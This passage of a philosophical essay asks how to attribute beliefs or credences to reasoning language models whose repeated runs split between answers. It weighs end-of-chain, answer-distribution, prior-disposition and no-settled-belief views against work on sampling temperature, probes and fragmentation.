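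The reply would rule out some of the evidence. Macar and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p 0.95, and Matta and colleagues at temperature 0.5. On a one-token question, an answer with a 0.7 share at temperature 1 would have a share of about 0.77 under the first settings and 0.845 under the second.

The distribution of a model's answers can depend heavily on the sampling temperature. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model trained to predict news events. They ran it ten times on each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% at the lowest temperature to 30% at the highest. Accuracy was roughly flat up to about 1.6, and the model's stated confidence stayed near 50% throughout. If the share of runs giving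 an answer were the model's credence in it at every temperature, the model would have been more than twice as sure of its forecasts at 0.2 as at 2.0, even though it knew the same things.

That result counts against reading credences from an arbitrary temperature, but not against reading them from one particular temperature. The agreement rate matches the model's stated confidence of 50% somewhere between the two extremes, but that doesn't show that the matching temperature is the correct one, because a rate that falls from 66% to 30% has to cross 50%.

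A deeper problem with the case for temperature 1 is that training made the probabilities at that setting good predictions of text. A probability of 0.7 for "A" is an estimate of how likely the text is to continue with "A". If the prompt reads like a struggling student's homework, a network that predicts text well will give wrong answers a fair share of the probability, even if it could work out the right one. Reasoning models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and can narrow the spread, so their probabilities at temperature 1 aren't pure predictions of text either. An experimenter who wants to estimate credences should still use temperature 1, because it is the least arbitrary setting available. Using it makes the measurement repeatable, but doesn't show that the measured probabilities are credences.

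### How a credence could get into the frequencies

Keeling and Street's other objection, which applies even at temperature 1, is that nobody has identified a mechanism that would make how often a model gives each answer reliably reflect its credences. They don't claim that no such mechanism exists, but they advise caution until someone finds one.

The sampling software does not rule out such a mechanism, even though the random draws come from outside the network. Icard illustrates his hypothesis with a Galton box, which is random in much the same way. Pebbles fall through rows of pins into slots at the bottom. The path of each pebble is a matter of chance, but the arrangement of the pins fixes how many are likely to land in each slot. In a language model, the software supplies the chance, and the weights, like the pins, fix how likely each outcome is. It matters whether the weights produce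 70% A because of how plausible A is, given what the model has learned, or for some other reason.

Icard's third condition offers a way to find out, since a credence should guide decisions as well as answers. Suppose a bet pays $1 if A is right and loses $2 if B is right. With a credence of 0.7 in A, the expected gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, or 10 cents, so someone who wants money should always take it. Someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it takes the bet 70% of the time, but she nearly always takes it if she imagines many outcomes.

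Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether anything like a credence guides the decisions of nine models. They asked 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment will score higher. Some questions asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision, told the model how bad each kind of mistake would be, or offered a bet. They then assumed that the model had one hidden degree of belief about each case, inferred it from some of the answers, and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

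This is good evidence that capable models act as if they had credences, but weaker evidence for the distribution view. The strongest models nearly always took an action when the hidden number was above a certain level and nearly never when it was below, unlike someone who imagines one outcome and acts on it. Smolin and Wilder also inferred the hidden number from stated probabilities and decisions, not from how often a model gave each answer. An experimenter could compare answer frequencies with decisions by asking plain A-or-B questions many times at temperature 1, then finding the odds at which the same model starts to accept a bet on A. If the distribution view is right, a model that answers A in 70% of runs should start accepting when the bet needs a 70% chance of A to break even.

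Another part of their work makes it harder to claim that every run has the same credence. They had two of the models write five separate chains of thought about a case, and asked for a probability five times after each chain. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from which chain the model had written. What the model did after one chain still helped to predict what it would do after another, so the runs have something in common, but the reasoning in each run shifts it. A defender could say that the answer distribution gives the credence with which every run starts, and that each chain of thought revises it. This is reasonable, but the defender then has to give up the claim that a run ending in B still has credence 0.7 in A when it answers.

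### Telling doubt from slips

Suppose a question needs 100 lines of easy arithmetic, and the model gets each line wrong with a probability of 0.36% and never notices a mistake. About 70% of runs will reach the right answer, so on the distribution view, the model has a credence of 0.7 in that answer. But in each run, the model is nearly certain of every line it writes, including the occasional wrong one.

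A model of human judgement, which Zhu and colleagues take from work by Costello and Watts as a rival to the Bayesian sampler, makes the difficulty exact. In this model, a person draws cases from memory but misreads each one with probability d, taking a success for a failure or the reverse. If the underlying probability is P, she counts a success with probability (1 − 2d)P + d. The same formula gives the share of runs in which a reasoning model answers A to a two-answer question, if P is its credence in A, it draws A at that rate, and d is the chance that a slip swaps the answer. Very different combinations of P and d can therefore produce the same share.

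| Credence in A | Chance that a slip swaps the answer | Share of runs ending in A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The experimenter can't tell from the share which row she is in, however many runs she adds. Zhu and colleagues faced the same problem with people. For simple events, the Bayesian sampler and the misreading model predict the same average judgements whenever d equals β/(N + 2β). To distinguish the models, they had to ask about conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is frosty given that it is icy. The Bayesian sampler fitted the averages of those judgements better, but which model fitted people's individual answers better depended on how many samples they were assumed to draw.

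Slips should lower one's confidence, as a defender might answer, but not in the way the distribution view implies. Someone who knows that she gets three in ten long calculations wrong ought to be only about 70% sure of her result, whichever answer she reaches. If she slips without knowing it and reaches B, she has reason to be about 70% sure of B. The distribution view assigns fixed credences to A and B, so her credence in B would still be 0.3.

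The pattern of wrong answers can also help to separate doubt from slips. If the model is undecided between two readings of a problem, most of the 30 stray runs should give the same wrong answer, the one that follows from the other reading. Slips in arithmetic should produce many different wrong numbers. This evidence isn't decisive, because some slips, such as dropping a minus sign, are common enough to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

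A better test is to go back to the step where a run went wrong. Macar and colleagues cut chains of thought off at a chosen sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there. If 99 of the 100 continuations get the step right, the original run slipped. If about 30 repeat the error, the model has a real tendency to go either way at that point, and 0.3 is at least a candidate for its credence in the mistaken step. Giving the model a calculator also helps, because it removes arithmetic slips without adding information about the question, so any spread that remains needs another explanation. Even then, the share of runs that give an answer can mislead, since a model may know an answer that it never happens to sample, and Matta and colleagues found that answer frequencies often break the rules of probability.

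The spread of answers is most likely to reflect doubt when the runs split at an identifiable choice, the model picks different options when it faces that choice afresh, and relevant evidence changes how often it picks each one. It is more likely to reflect error when the mistakes occur at scattered places and disappear on a second attempt. Hard problems can fall between the two. On research-level mathematics questions like those that GPT-5.5 Pro got right in only some runs, the model may find the key idea in one run and be able to check that it works, leaving little reason for doubt, but miss the idea in another run and guess. If so, a single credence for all the runs would be too low for the first run and too high for the second.

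## The view that the belief is a disposition held before reasoning

Two runs that end in different answers have the same activations, apart from rounding, when the software draws the first token of reasoning. On the prior-disposition view, the model's belief is a state it is already in at that moment, whether the reasoning then expresses that belief or overturns it. In the invented example, the reasoning overturns a slight lean towards B in 70 runs.

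We already think of most human beliefs this way. For example, someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. A belief can also guide what someone does without coming to mind. In *Doxastic Dispositions*, Paterson (2018) imagines Katy, who knocks a glass she believes to be precious out of a cupboard and catches it without thinking. Her belief explains the catch, although she drew no conclusion about the glass at the time.

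These examples suggest an argument against the end-of-chain view. If a belief is a standing readiness to act and think in certain ways, then a passing judgement may be only a manifestation of it, as the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on belief points out. On Chalmers's suggestion, a language model's standing readiness would lie in its weights, which all 100 runs share.

The view fits best where reasoning adds little, as on the law school questions, most of which GPT-5 got right without it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the answer a model would give without reasoning also steers its reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions to three small models with no special training in reasoning, and treated the probability of each option under direct answering as a proxy for the model's prior belief. They measured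 the strength of the belief by its entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

H = −(1 / log n) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

n is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. If a model gives two options probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, H is about 0.29, which indicates a fairly strong belief. The forced answers in the invented example have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, so H is about 0.99 and the belief is nearly as weak as possible.

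When the prior belief was strong, the models wrote shorter chains of thought, and these were more likely to support the answer the model would have given anyway, right or wrong. When the belief was weak, the answers varied more. Wan and colleagues did most of this analysis on one model and a set of commonsense questions. On algebra problems, however, the three models had hardly any prior answer for the reasoning to bring out. They got 22% to 29% right when answering directly, compared with 20% for guessing among five options, and 34% to 53% right with reasoning.

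### Three readings of "what it believes beforehand"

The forced answer is the easiest candidate to measure, but it has the same weakness as the distribution view. The model gives B in 55 out of 100 forced answers, so the forced answer is a distribution too, and it changes with the temperature. Training also doesn't prepare a reasoning model to answer without reasoning, so its forced answers may be worse than its knowledge would allow.

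The belief could instead be an internal state that a probe reads at the last token of the prompt. All 100 runs share this state, so the sampler can't affect it. But what a probe finds depends on what the experimenter trained it to predict. In the invented example, a probe trained on how runs end can do no better than give A a probability of 0.7, which is the distribution view's credence obtained with less computation. Such experiments show how early the answer becomes predictable, not what the model takes to be true. A probe trained to tell true statements from false ones might give A 0.9 or 0.2, and only this kind of probe gives the prior-disposition view a claim distinct from the distribution view's.

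Another view is that the model believes whatever it would conclude if it reasoned. This is a natural way to talk about people. We might say that an accountant "thinks" a certain deduction is legal, meaning that she would say so after a minute's thought. But the reasoning model has no single answer that it would reach. It would reach A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, which brings us back to the distribution view. Saying that the model believes the likelier answer only simplifies that distribution. Fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, does give a definite answer that the run would reach. But a different seed would give the model a different belief without any change to the model, so this is the end-of-chain view applied to a run that hasn't happened yet.

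### Believing and being ready to believe

Robert Audi's 1994 paper *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* raises a more basic objection to that last reading. A dispositional belief is one you already have, like the sleeper's about Paris. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief once you consider the question. Paterson explains the difference with an example from the philosopher William Lycan, whose wife Mary could tell you at once that she is less than eighteen feet tall. Lycan thinks she already believes it, but then she presumably also believes that she is less than nineteen feet tall, less than twenty, and so on forever. Audi thinks this credits people with far too many beliefs, and that Mary is only disposed to believe these things. Paterson compares her to glasses that darken in sunlight. Indoors, the lenses don't yet filter light the way dark lenses do,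 but they are disposed to start doing so when the sun hits them.

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for 4,738 × 6,291. A good model might work through the partial products and reach 29,806,758 in all 100 runs. If a model believes whatever it would conclude after reasoning, it believed that the product was 29,806,758 before it wrote any working. By the same standard, every child who has learned long multiplication believes the product of every pair of numbers. Yet nothing the model does beforehand depends on that number. If it had to answer without reasoning, it might get the first digits and the last one right and guess the middle. It would also have little basis for saying whether the product was above 29,806,000. Before reasoning, then, the model is ready to believe the right answer but does not yet believe it.

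The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry describes a more generous view than Audi's, associated with Dennett, on which you implicitly believe anything you could swiftly derive from what you explicitly believe. If you explicitly believe that there are eight planets, you implicitly believe that there are fewer than nine and fewer than ten. On this view, Mary does believe that she is under eighteen feet tall. But a page of long multiplication isn't swift, so the model still lacks a belief about the product. Swiftness comes in degrees, so there is no sharp boundary, but we can measure how many tokens of reasoning a model needs before it gives the answer reliably. The prior-disposition view is most plausible when that number is close to zero.

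Audi's argument also weakens the case for forced answers. He thinks people who answer questions like Mary's without having to think probably form the belief on the spot, rather than having had it all along. The same could be true of a model that answers at once, so an experimenter needs more than a quick reply to show that the model already had the belief. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel borrows Gilbert Ryle's point that a belief shows itself in many ways. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tells others so, objects when they deny it and skates warily. A model that believes that Paris is the capital of France should, without reasoning, name Paris, reject Lyon and plan a visit to the French government in Paris. If the lean towards B in the invented example appears only when the experimenter asks the question in one form, it looks more like a guess that the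 question prompted.

### What an internal state has to do to count as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn this kind of demand into a standard for internal states. They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs in language models, partly because the usual methods, such as offering bets, don't work on a model that can't collect its winnings and may not care about them. So they propose looking for a representation of truth inside the network, and give four criteria for treating one as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

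Accuracy requires that what a probe reads from the state be mostly right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model does well. This is hard to apply before reasoning, because runs split mostly on questions where nobody can say in advance what the model should already know. An experimenter therefore has to train the probe on easy questions and hope that it carries over. Herrmann and Levinstein have shown that it may not. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were more than 80% accurate on statements of common facts, none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth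 in the original sentences but not in the new ones.

Coherence requires the state to follow the rules of logic and probability, and to stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. If the state at the end of the prompt gives B a credence of 0.55, it should still do so when the experimenter lists B before A, and it should give 0.45 to the claim that B is wrong. Each rewording is a new prompt with new activations, so an experimenter has to compare many states. A lean as slight as 0.55 might easily disappear when the prompt is reworded. Coherence is also not enough by itself, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

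Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, so that a probe trained on the locations of cities also works on medicine or economics. Without it, a probe can't be trusted on the questions where it would be most useful. Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements about cities differed between positive and negative phrasings. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) describes task-specific encodings of facts across multiple-choice questions, open questions, filling in a blank, and judging a statement true or false. If a model stores a fact separately for each way of asking, a state read after a multiple-choice prompt might not show how the model would have answered an open question. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as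 a practical requirement, and expect that better tools may find patterns that a simple probe misses.

The last criterion, use, requires that the model draw on the state to decide what to output. In a reasoning model, an experimenter could edit the state at the end of the prompt, pushing it from B towards A, then sample 100 forced answers and 100 full runs. If only the forced answers change, the state produces a first guess that doesn't affect the answer the model reaches by reasoning, and it would be odd to call that guess the model's belief. If the full runs change too, the case for calling the state a belief is much stronger. Still, a belief can guide someone's thinking and then lose to a good argument, as Detective Fletcher's suspicion of Fred did, so the experimenter should check how the edit affects the reasoning as well as the final answer.

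It is less clear how the model's state before reasoning should relate to its conclusion afterwards. On the standard Bayesian account, a person's credences change only when she learns something new, E, and her new credences are her old ones conditional on E, P₁ = P₀(· | E). A chain of thought adds no outside evidence, so a model that starts with credence 0.45 in A and ends nearly certain of A breaks this rule. So does a person who becomes sure of an answer by doing arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must meet any such condition during a conversation, so their standard does not rule out a prior belief that reasoning reverses.

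### Answers a model recognises but never gives

The best evidence that a model can hold more knowledge than its answers show comes from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025). The researchers tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2) on about 1,700 factual questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a record label or an author. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 1 and had another language model mark them right or wrong. If the correct answer from their dataset was not among the samples, they added it to them.

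Gekhman and colleagues then compared ways of scoring the candidates, using a measure called K. K is the proportion of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher. Two external scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability that the model generates the answer, and the other is the probability that it says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, trained on separate questions, that reads the model's activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer.

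One question is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58. The scores are from Gemma 2.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
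| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probability orders three of these pairs correctly, the "True" probability orders five, and the probe orders all eight. Across all questions, K averaged 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, and the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

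In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet in 9% of questions, the probe ranked a correct answer that the model never produced above every wrong candidate. Under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%. An answer that a model gives 0.3% of the time would be missing from 1,000 samples only about one time in twenty. So on the distribution view, the model's credence in the right answer to these questions is probably below 0.3%, even though something inside the network ranks that answer above every wrong candidate.

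Gemma almost never answers "BMW Group" when asked who makes the B58, yet it gives a 98% probability to "True" when asked whether that answer is right, exactly the same as when the proposed answer is "Volvo Buses". If answer frequencies are credences, the model has two very different credences that BMW Group makes the B58. A defender of the distribution view might say that the experimenters should find the model's credence in an answer by asking whether it is right and counting how often the model says yes. The "True" probability measures this, and it beat the other external scores in every setting. But the distribution view gives no reason to choose this credence over the other.

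The result supports the prior-disposition view less than it might seem to. The probe read the question together with a candidate answer, so the result shows that the model's activations distinguish the right answer once someone has supplied it, not that they already contained the answer at the end of the prompt. That fits what Audi calls a disposition to believe at least as well as it fits a belief. Ranking an answer first also doesn't show confidence in it, and the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465. A state that never leads the model to the right answer in 1,000 attempts also does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, at least when the model has to produce an answer rather than check one.

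Later work suggests that whether a model recalls a stored fact depends partly on the question. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* (2026), models recall facts more easily when a query resembles the text they learned them from, so what looks like hidden knowledge may be recall that works only in some contexts. Similarly, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some of people's standing beliefs are easier to access than others, and that how they come to mind depends on the prompt. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys* also finds that thinking before answering helps most with rare facts and with reverse questions, which ask for a fact in the opposite direction from the usual one. It cites work that attributes the benefit both to the extra tokens, which give the network more room to compute, and to writing down related facts, which makes the needed fact easier to recall.

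This should narrow the gap for reasoning models, because some answers that a model never gives directly will turn up after it has reasoned. It also supports the idea that reasoning often retrieves what is already stored in the weights. But solving a problem is different from recalling an author's name, because there may be no stored answer to retrieve. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) studied school arithmetic problems on which a chain of thought had gone wrong. The researchers copied activations from single tokens of the chain into a second run of the same model, which had to answer the question directly, and some of these activations led it to the correct answer. So the failed chain contained useful information that its conclusion didn't reflect, but the model computed that information during the reasoning, not before it.

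For most questions, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) finds a direction in the model's activations on the direct prompt that leads to the correct answer. This holds even for most of the questions that the model got wrong both with and without a chain of thought, which is good evidence that the model has the means to solve the problem without writing out the steps. But the experimenters had to push the activations in that direction. Without the push, the model gave wrong answers to the questions it had got wrong, and it is hard to see why the answer it would have given after a push should count as what it believed.

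## The view that split answers show no settled belief

The end-of-chain, distribution and prior-disposition views all assume that a reasoning model believes something about the question, but differ on where to find that belief. On the no-settled-belief view, there may be no such belief. The model in the invented example answers A in 70 runs and B in 30. On this view, once we know this split and how the model behaves in each run, no further fact makes A or B its real opinion.

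When a person's statements conflict, we usually look at what she does. If she says that a dog is harmless but crosses the road to avoid it, she probably thinks it is dangerous. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is hard with a model that only holds conversations, because its statements are its only actions. If it contradicts itself, it is unclear what evidence could show which statement it believes. Combining the answers into a credence would avoid having to choose between them, but only if how often the model gives an answer tracks its credence in that answer, which Keeling and Street doubt.

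### Between believing and not believing

People can be in a similar position. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Eric Schwitzgebel argued that sometimes it is not quite accurate to say either that a person believes something or that she doesn't. One of his examples in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. If believing something is having a cluster of tendencies to say, infer, feel and do certain things, Juliet has only some of those that go with believing in equality.

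Schwitzgebel compares her to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after a print job. He might tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. The most careful answer is to say when it crashes and when it doesn't, and then there is nothing left to discover about whether it is really stable. *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends the general idea that facts about belief depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience. A representationalist would object that some inner state might still show which answer the model believes. Schwitzgebel replies that an inner state is a belief only if it plays a certain role, and that it may play that role only partly.

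Split answers could instead mean that the model is unsure, with a credence of, say, 0.7 in A. This explanation fits much better if the model answers "probably A" in most runs than if it states A flatly in 70 runs and B flatly in 30. Someone who is 70% sure tends to hedge or look for a second opinion, so a credence of 0.7 would predict the totals in the second case but not the flat answers. *Fragmentation and information access* (Elga and Rayo 2019) describes a similar case, in which a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but, when working with a sketch artist, just as confidently produces a sketch of a fat man with no beard. If she were simply uncertain, we would expect her to hesitate, and she doesn't.

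Schwitzgebel also considers the idea that Juliet's belief shifts with the situation, which resembles the end-of-chain view. He objects that this leaves us nothing to say about what she believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. We could likewise ask what a model believes when nobody is running it. He also doesn't want to say that she believes both things, though Beckmann and Butlin would allow this for a single character whose runs disagree. We would have to add in which respects she believes each, and that addition would already tell us everything we need.

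One weakness of the comparison with Juliet is that her tendencies divide in a way we can describe, between her considered arguments and her spontaneous reactions, just as the computer's crashes follow print jobs. In the invented example, only random draws separate the 70 runs from the 30, so the careful description Schwitzgebel asks for is little more than the figure 70/30. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom has suggested that in-between believing is just a degree of belief that is very sensitive to context, and for a purely random split a number does seem to leave little out. Schwitzgebel thinks a single number is often inadequate because tendencies vary along many dimensions. His view better fits the gap between the model's forced answers, which lean towards B, and its reasoned ones, which favour A.

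### The game of twenty questions

A model can also talk as if it had something definite in mind when it doesn't. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. Suppose a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what it was. The chatbot might name a teapot, but if the person regenerates that reply, it might name a vase, and both fit all its earlier answers. If it had chosen an object at the start, it would have named the same one both times. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it never commits to an object and generates each answer to be consistent with the ones before.

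Regenerating a reply is a good test because both replies start from the same text, and so from practically the same activations. Those activations could encode a favourite object, but not a choice that differs between replies.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, ran a simpler test on 17 models. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model picks a number and answers truthfully, the ten rates at which it says yes must add up to 1, whichever numbers it tends to pick. Seven of the models said no every time, so their totals were 0. The five reasoning models' totals ranged from about 0 to 0.64. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.09, but its total was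 2.18 when it had only three numbers to choose from.

A written chain of thought changes the example, because a model can now commit itself in text. Shanahan and colleagues noted in a footnote that an agent could easily solve the problem by recording its object in an internal monologue that the user doesn't see. This works only if the model can still read the text later, and standard chat interfaces discard the reasoning after each turn. In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) prove that a model that sees only the public conversation can't both keep a word secret and answer consistently with it. If two words fit the conversation so far, the model's reply has the same probabilities whichever word is supposed to be the secret.

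They also had four open reasoning models host games of Hangman. After four turns, they copied the conversation several times. In one copy they asked the model for its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters revealed so far. The models stuck to one word in 2% to 12% of games when the software discarded their reasoning, compared with 82% to 98% when it kept the reasoning. In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness. Keeping the reasoning helped less there, and one model was consistent in only 16% of conversations. So a written commitment makes consistency possible but doesn't guarantee it.

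The result of regenerating one of the 100 runs depends on where the software starts. If it restarts from the first word of reasoning, the new run ends in A 70% of the time, whatever the last one concluded. If it keeps a chain of thought that concludes B and regenerates only the final answer, that answer will nearly always be B. The no-settled-belief view is therefore more plausible about the model before it reasons than about a finished run. Schwitzgebel can accept this, since he allows that all of a person's tendencies may agree briefly and then become mixed again.

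The game also differs from an ordinary question because there is no object until the player chooses one, whereas whether A is right doesn't depend on any choice by the model. The model's weights may contain a good deal of evidence about this. The example shows that a confident answer may not report anything that existed before the model generated it, but it doesn't show that the model had no leaning at all.

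### When the answer depends on how one asks

Elga and Rayo offer an explanation of how a leaning can show up in some answers and not in others. Their character Jack can't remember who lives in apartment 23-H when someone asks him. But when someone asks how he knows his neighbour Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she's the person in 23-H. He has the information but can use it for only one of the two tasks, much as a phone book makes it easy to find the number for a name and very hard to find the name for a number.

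Philosophers call this fragmentation, and it can produce conflicts as well as gaps. In an example that Elga and Rayo adapt from David Lewis, a man treats Charing Cross Road as running east–west when he walks to Leicester Square, and north–south when he goes by train. They also cite Andy Egan's suggestion that fragmentation may be nearly indispensable for creatures like us, who form beliefs immediately from senses that sometimes mislead. They describe a fragmented person with an access table, which lists the situations that call for a piece of information and what the person can use in each. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, each situation gets its own set of credences.

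Gemma 2 is in much the same position as Jack. In an example from Gekhman and colleagues, it almost never gives the correct answer, "Volvo Buses", when asked who makes the Volvo B58 bus, but when someone proposes that answer, it says with 98% probability that the answer is right. An access table would have separate rows for naming the maker and checking a proposed maker, so we couldn't say whether Gemma believes that Volvo Buses makes the B58 until we said which row we meant. Elga and Rayo reject the rule that a person believes whatever she can use in at least one situation. They prefer to attribute a belief when the table predicts enough of the behaviour that usually goes with it. By that standard, it is doubtful that Gemma believes this, since it usually names BMW instead.

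Fragmentation can also help explain what reasoning does. Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people need a moment to think of "dreamt", although they already knew how to spell it. Solving the puzzle makes old information available for a new purpose. A chain of thought may often do the same for a model, which would explain why the forced and reasoned answers in the invented example lean different ways.

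It is less clear that fragmentation explains the 70/30 split, because all 100 runs answer the same question in the same words. We could treat each chain of thought as a separate situation, but the table would then have 100 rows and only list what happened. Elga and Rayo warn against dividing situations so finely that the table stops explaining anything. A coarser division might work. In the earlier economics example, two rows, one for runs where the model decides the constraint binds and one for runs where it decides the constraint doesn't, would predict most of the answers.

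The strongest models may also have less fragmented beliefs. Smolin and Wilder put the same decision to models in different forms. Some prompts told the model to act if the chance of an event was above a third, some told it to treat missing the event as twice as bad as a false alarm, and some offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. All of these call for the same choice. In weaker models, such as Gemma 3 4B, the degree of belief needed to act varied with the form of the question and was often higher for bets. In the strongest models, these differences largely disappeared. This is evidence that a capable model's beliefs about such cases don't depend much on how one asks, though the study covered only three kinds of yes-or-no judgement.

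### Letting the purpose decide

If no single answer is right for every way of asking, a pluralist version of the view could let the purpose of the question determine both what holds the belief, such as a run or the model, and what kind of belief is in question. Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* supplies part of the argument, since it recommends choosing a concept of belief by what matters most to us. Elga and Rayo are open to a similar attitude. On one reading of their access tables, a theorist makes no claim about which table a person really has and judges each by how useful it is.

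| Who is asking | What holds the belief | What the belief is |
|---|---|---|
| A user whose coding agent has just traced a bug to the database | The run | The conclusion it has reached and is building on |
| A developer predicting what a million users will read | The model | The answer distribution |
| A researcher checking whether training has removed a dangerous fact | The weights | Whatever the model can still state or recognise, however one asks |

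Smolin and Wilder generally predicted a model's decisions better from answers given after the same chain of thought than after a different one. A user who has the transcript should therefore use it, but a developer thinking about future runs doesn't have one.

How freely we should talk of belief also depends on the kind of system. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan doesn't object to saying casually that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper. He is more cautious about using the word in its full sense, because a simple chatbot can't look to see whether a pot is full of water and change its mind. Less caution is needed as systems gain vision, tools and the ability to act.

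Under pluralism, people's purposes affect which belief they attribute to a model, but they don't change the facts. The developer in the table still has to accept that 30% of users will read B. People could, however, attribute whatever belief suits them. A company could call the answer distribution the model's belief when that makes the model look careful, and cite a single run when it doesn't. Pluralism requires people to state their purpose before they look at the results, and it can't help two people who share a purpose and still disagree.

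### A model that is right in 90% of runs

If a model gives the right answer in 90 runs out of 100, most people would say that it knows the answer, but on a strict reading of the no-settled-belief view it has no settled belief, because its runs split. The strict reading also makes belief depend on how many times we ask. If a model gives an answer 99% of the time, five runs will all give that answer about 95% of the time, but 100 runs will all give it only about 37% of the time. At temperature 1, a model gives every possible token at least a tiny probability, so no answer has a probability of exactly 1, and on the strict reading the model wouldn't even believe that Paris is the capital of France.

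A defender of this view therefore needs a threshold, as does anyone who uses a "no belief" category like the one in MASK, a benchmark for lying. Any particular threshold looks arbitrary. If it is 90%, a model that gives an answer in 90% of runs believes it and one that gives it in 89% doesn't. An experimenter with 100 runs couldn't tell the two apart, because the standard error is three percentage points. A threshold also allows a model to believe each of several answers but not all of them together. If a model gives the right answer to each of three unrelated questions 90% of the time, it gets all three right only 73% of the time, which is below the threshold.

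Schwitzgebel replies that vague boundaries are normal for belief. Nobody can say at exactly what height a man becomes tall, yet some men plainly are tall. When a man is five foot eleven, it is usually best just to give his height. Schwitzgebel admits that adding a category for in-between cases doesn't remove the vagueness, because some cases will fall between plainly believing and in-between believing. That seems acceptable for a description, but more of a problem for a benchmark that has to put every question in a category.

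When someone needs a yes or no, their purpose can set the threshold. Suppose that relying on a right answer gains one point and relying on a wrong one loses c points. Relying on the model then gains points on average if it is right more than c/(1 + c) of the time. If a mistake loses 4 points, the threshold is 80%, and the model that is right in 90% of runs passes. If a mistake loses 19 points, the threshold is 95%, and the same model fails. The stakes change only whether "it believes A" is a good enough summary for that person, not what the model believes, just as the same computer was stable enough for games but not for a dissertation.

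A fixed share of answers is still a crude standard, because it treats all wrong answers alike, whatever caused them. On Schwitzgebel's account, some departures from the usual pattern don't count against a belief. A skater who believes that the ice is thin can fail to warn others because the sun is in his eyes, and still believe it. We can likewise say that the model believes the right answer if its ten wrong runs come from miscopying a number. We can't excuse those runs if the model weighed the evidence in them and reached the other answer, because excusing every exception would let us attribute any belief we liked.

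## Experiments on when the answer becomes settled

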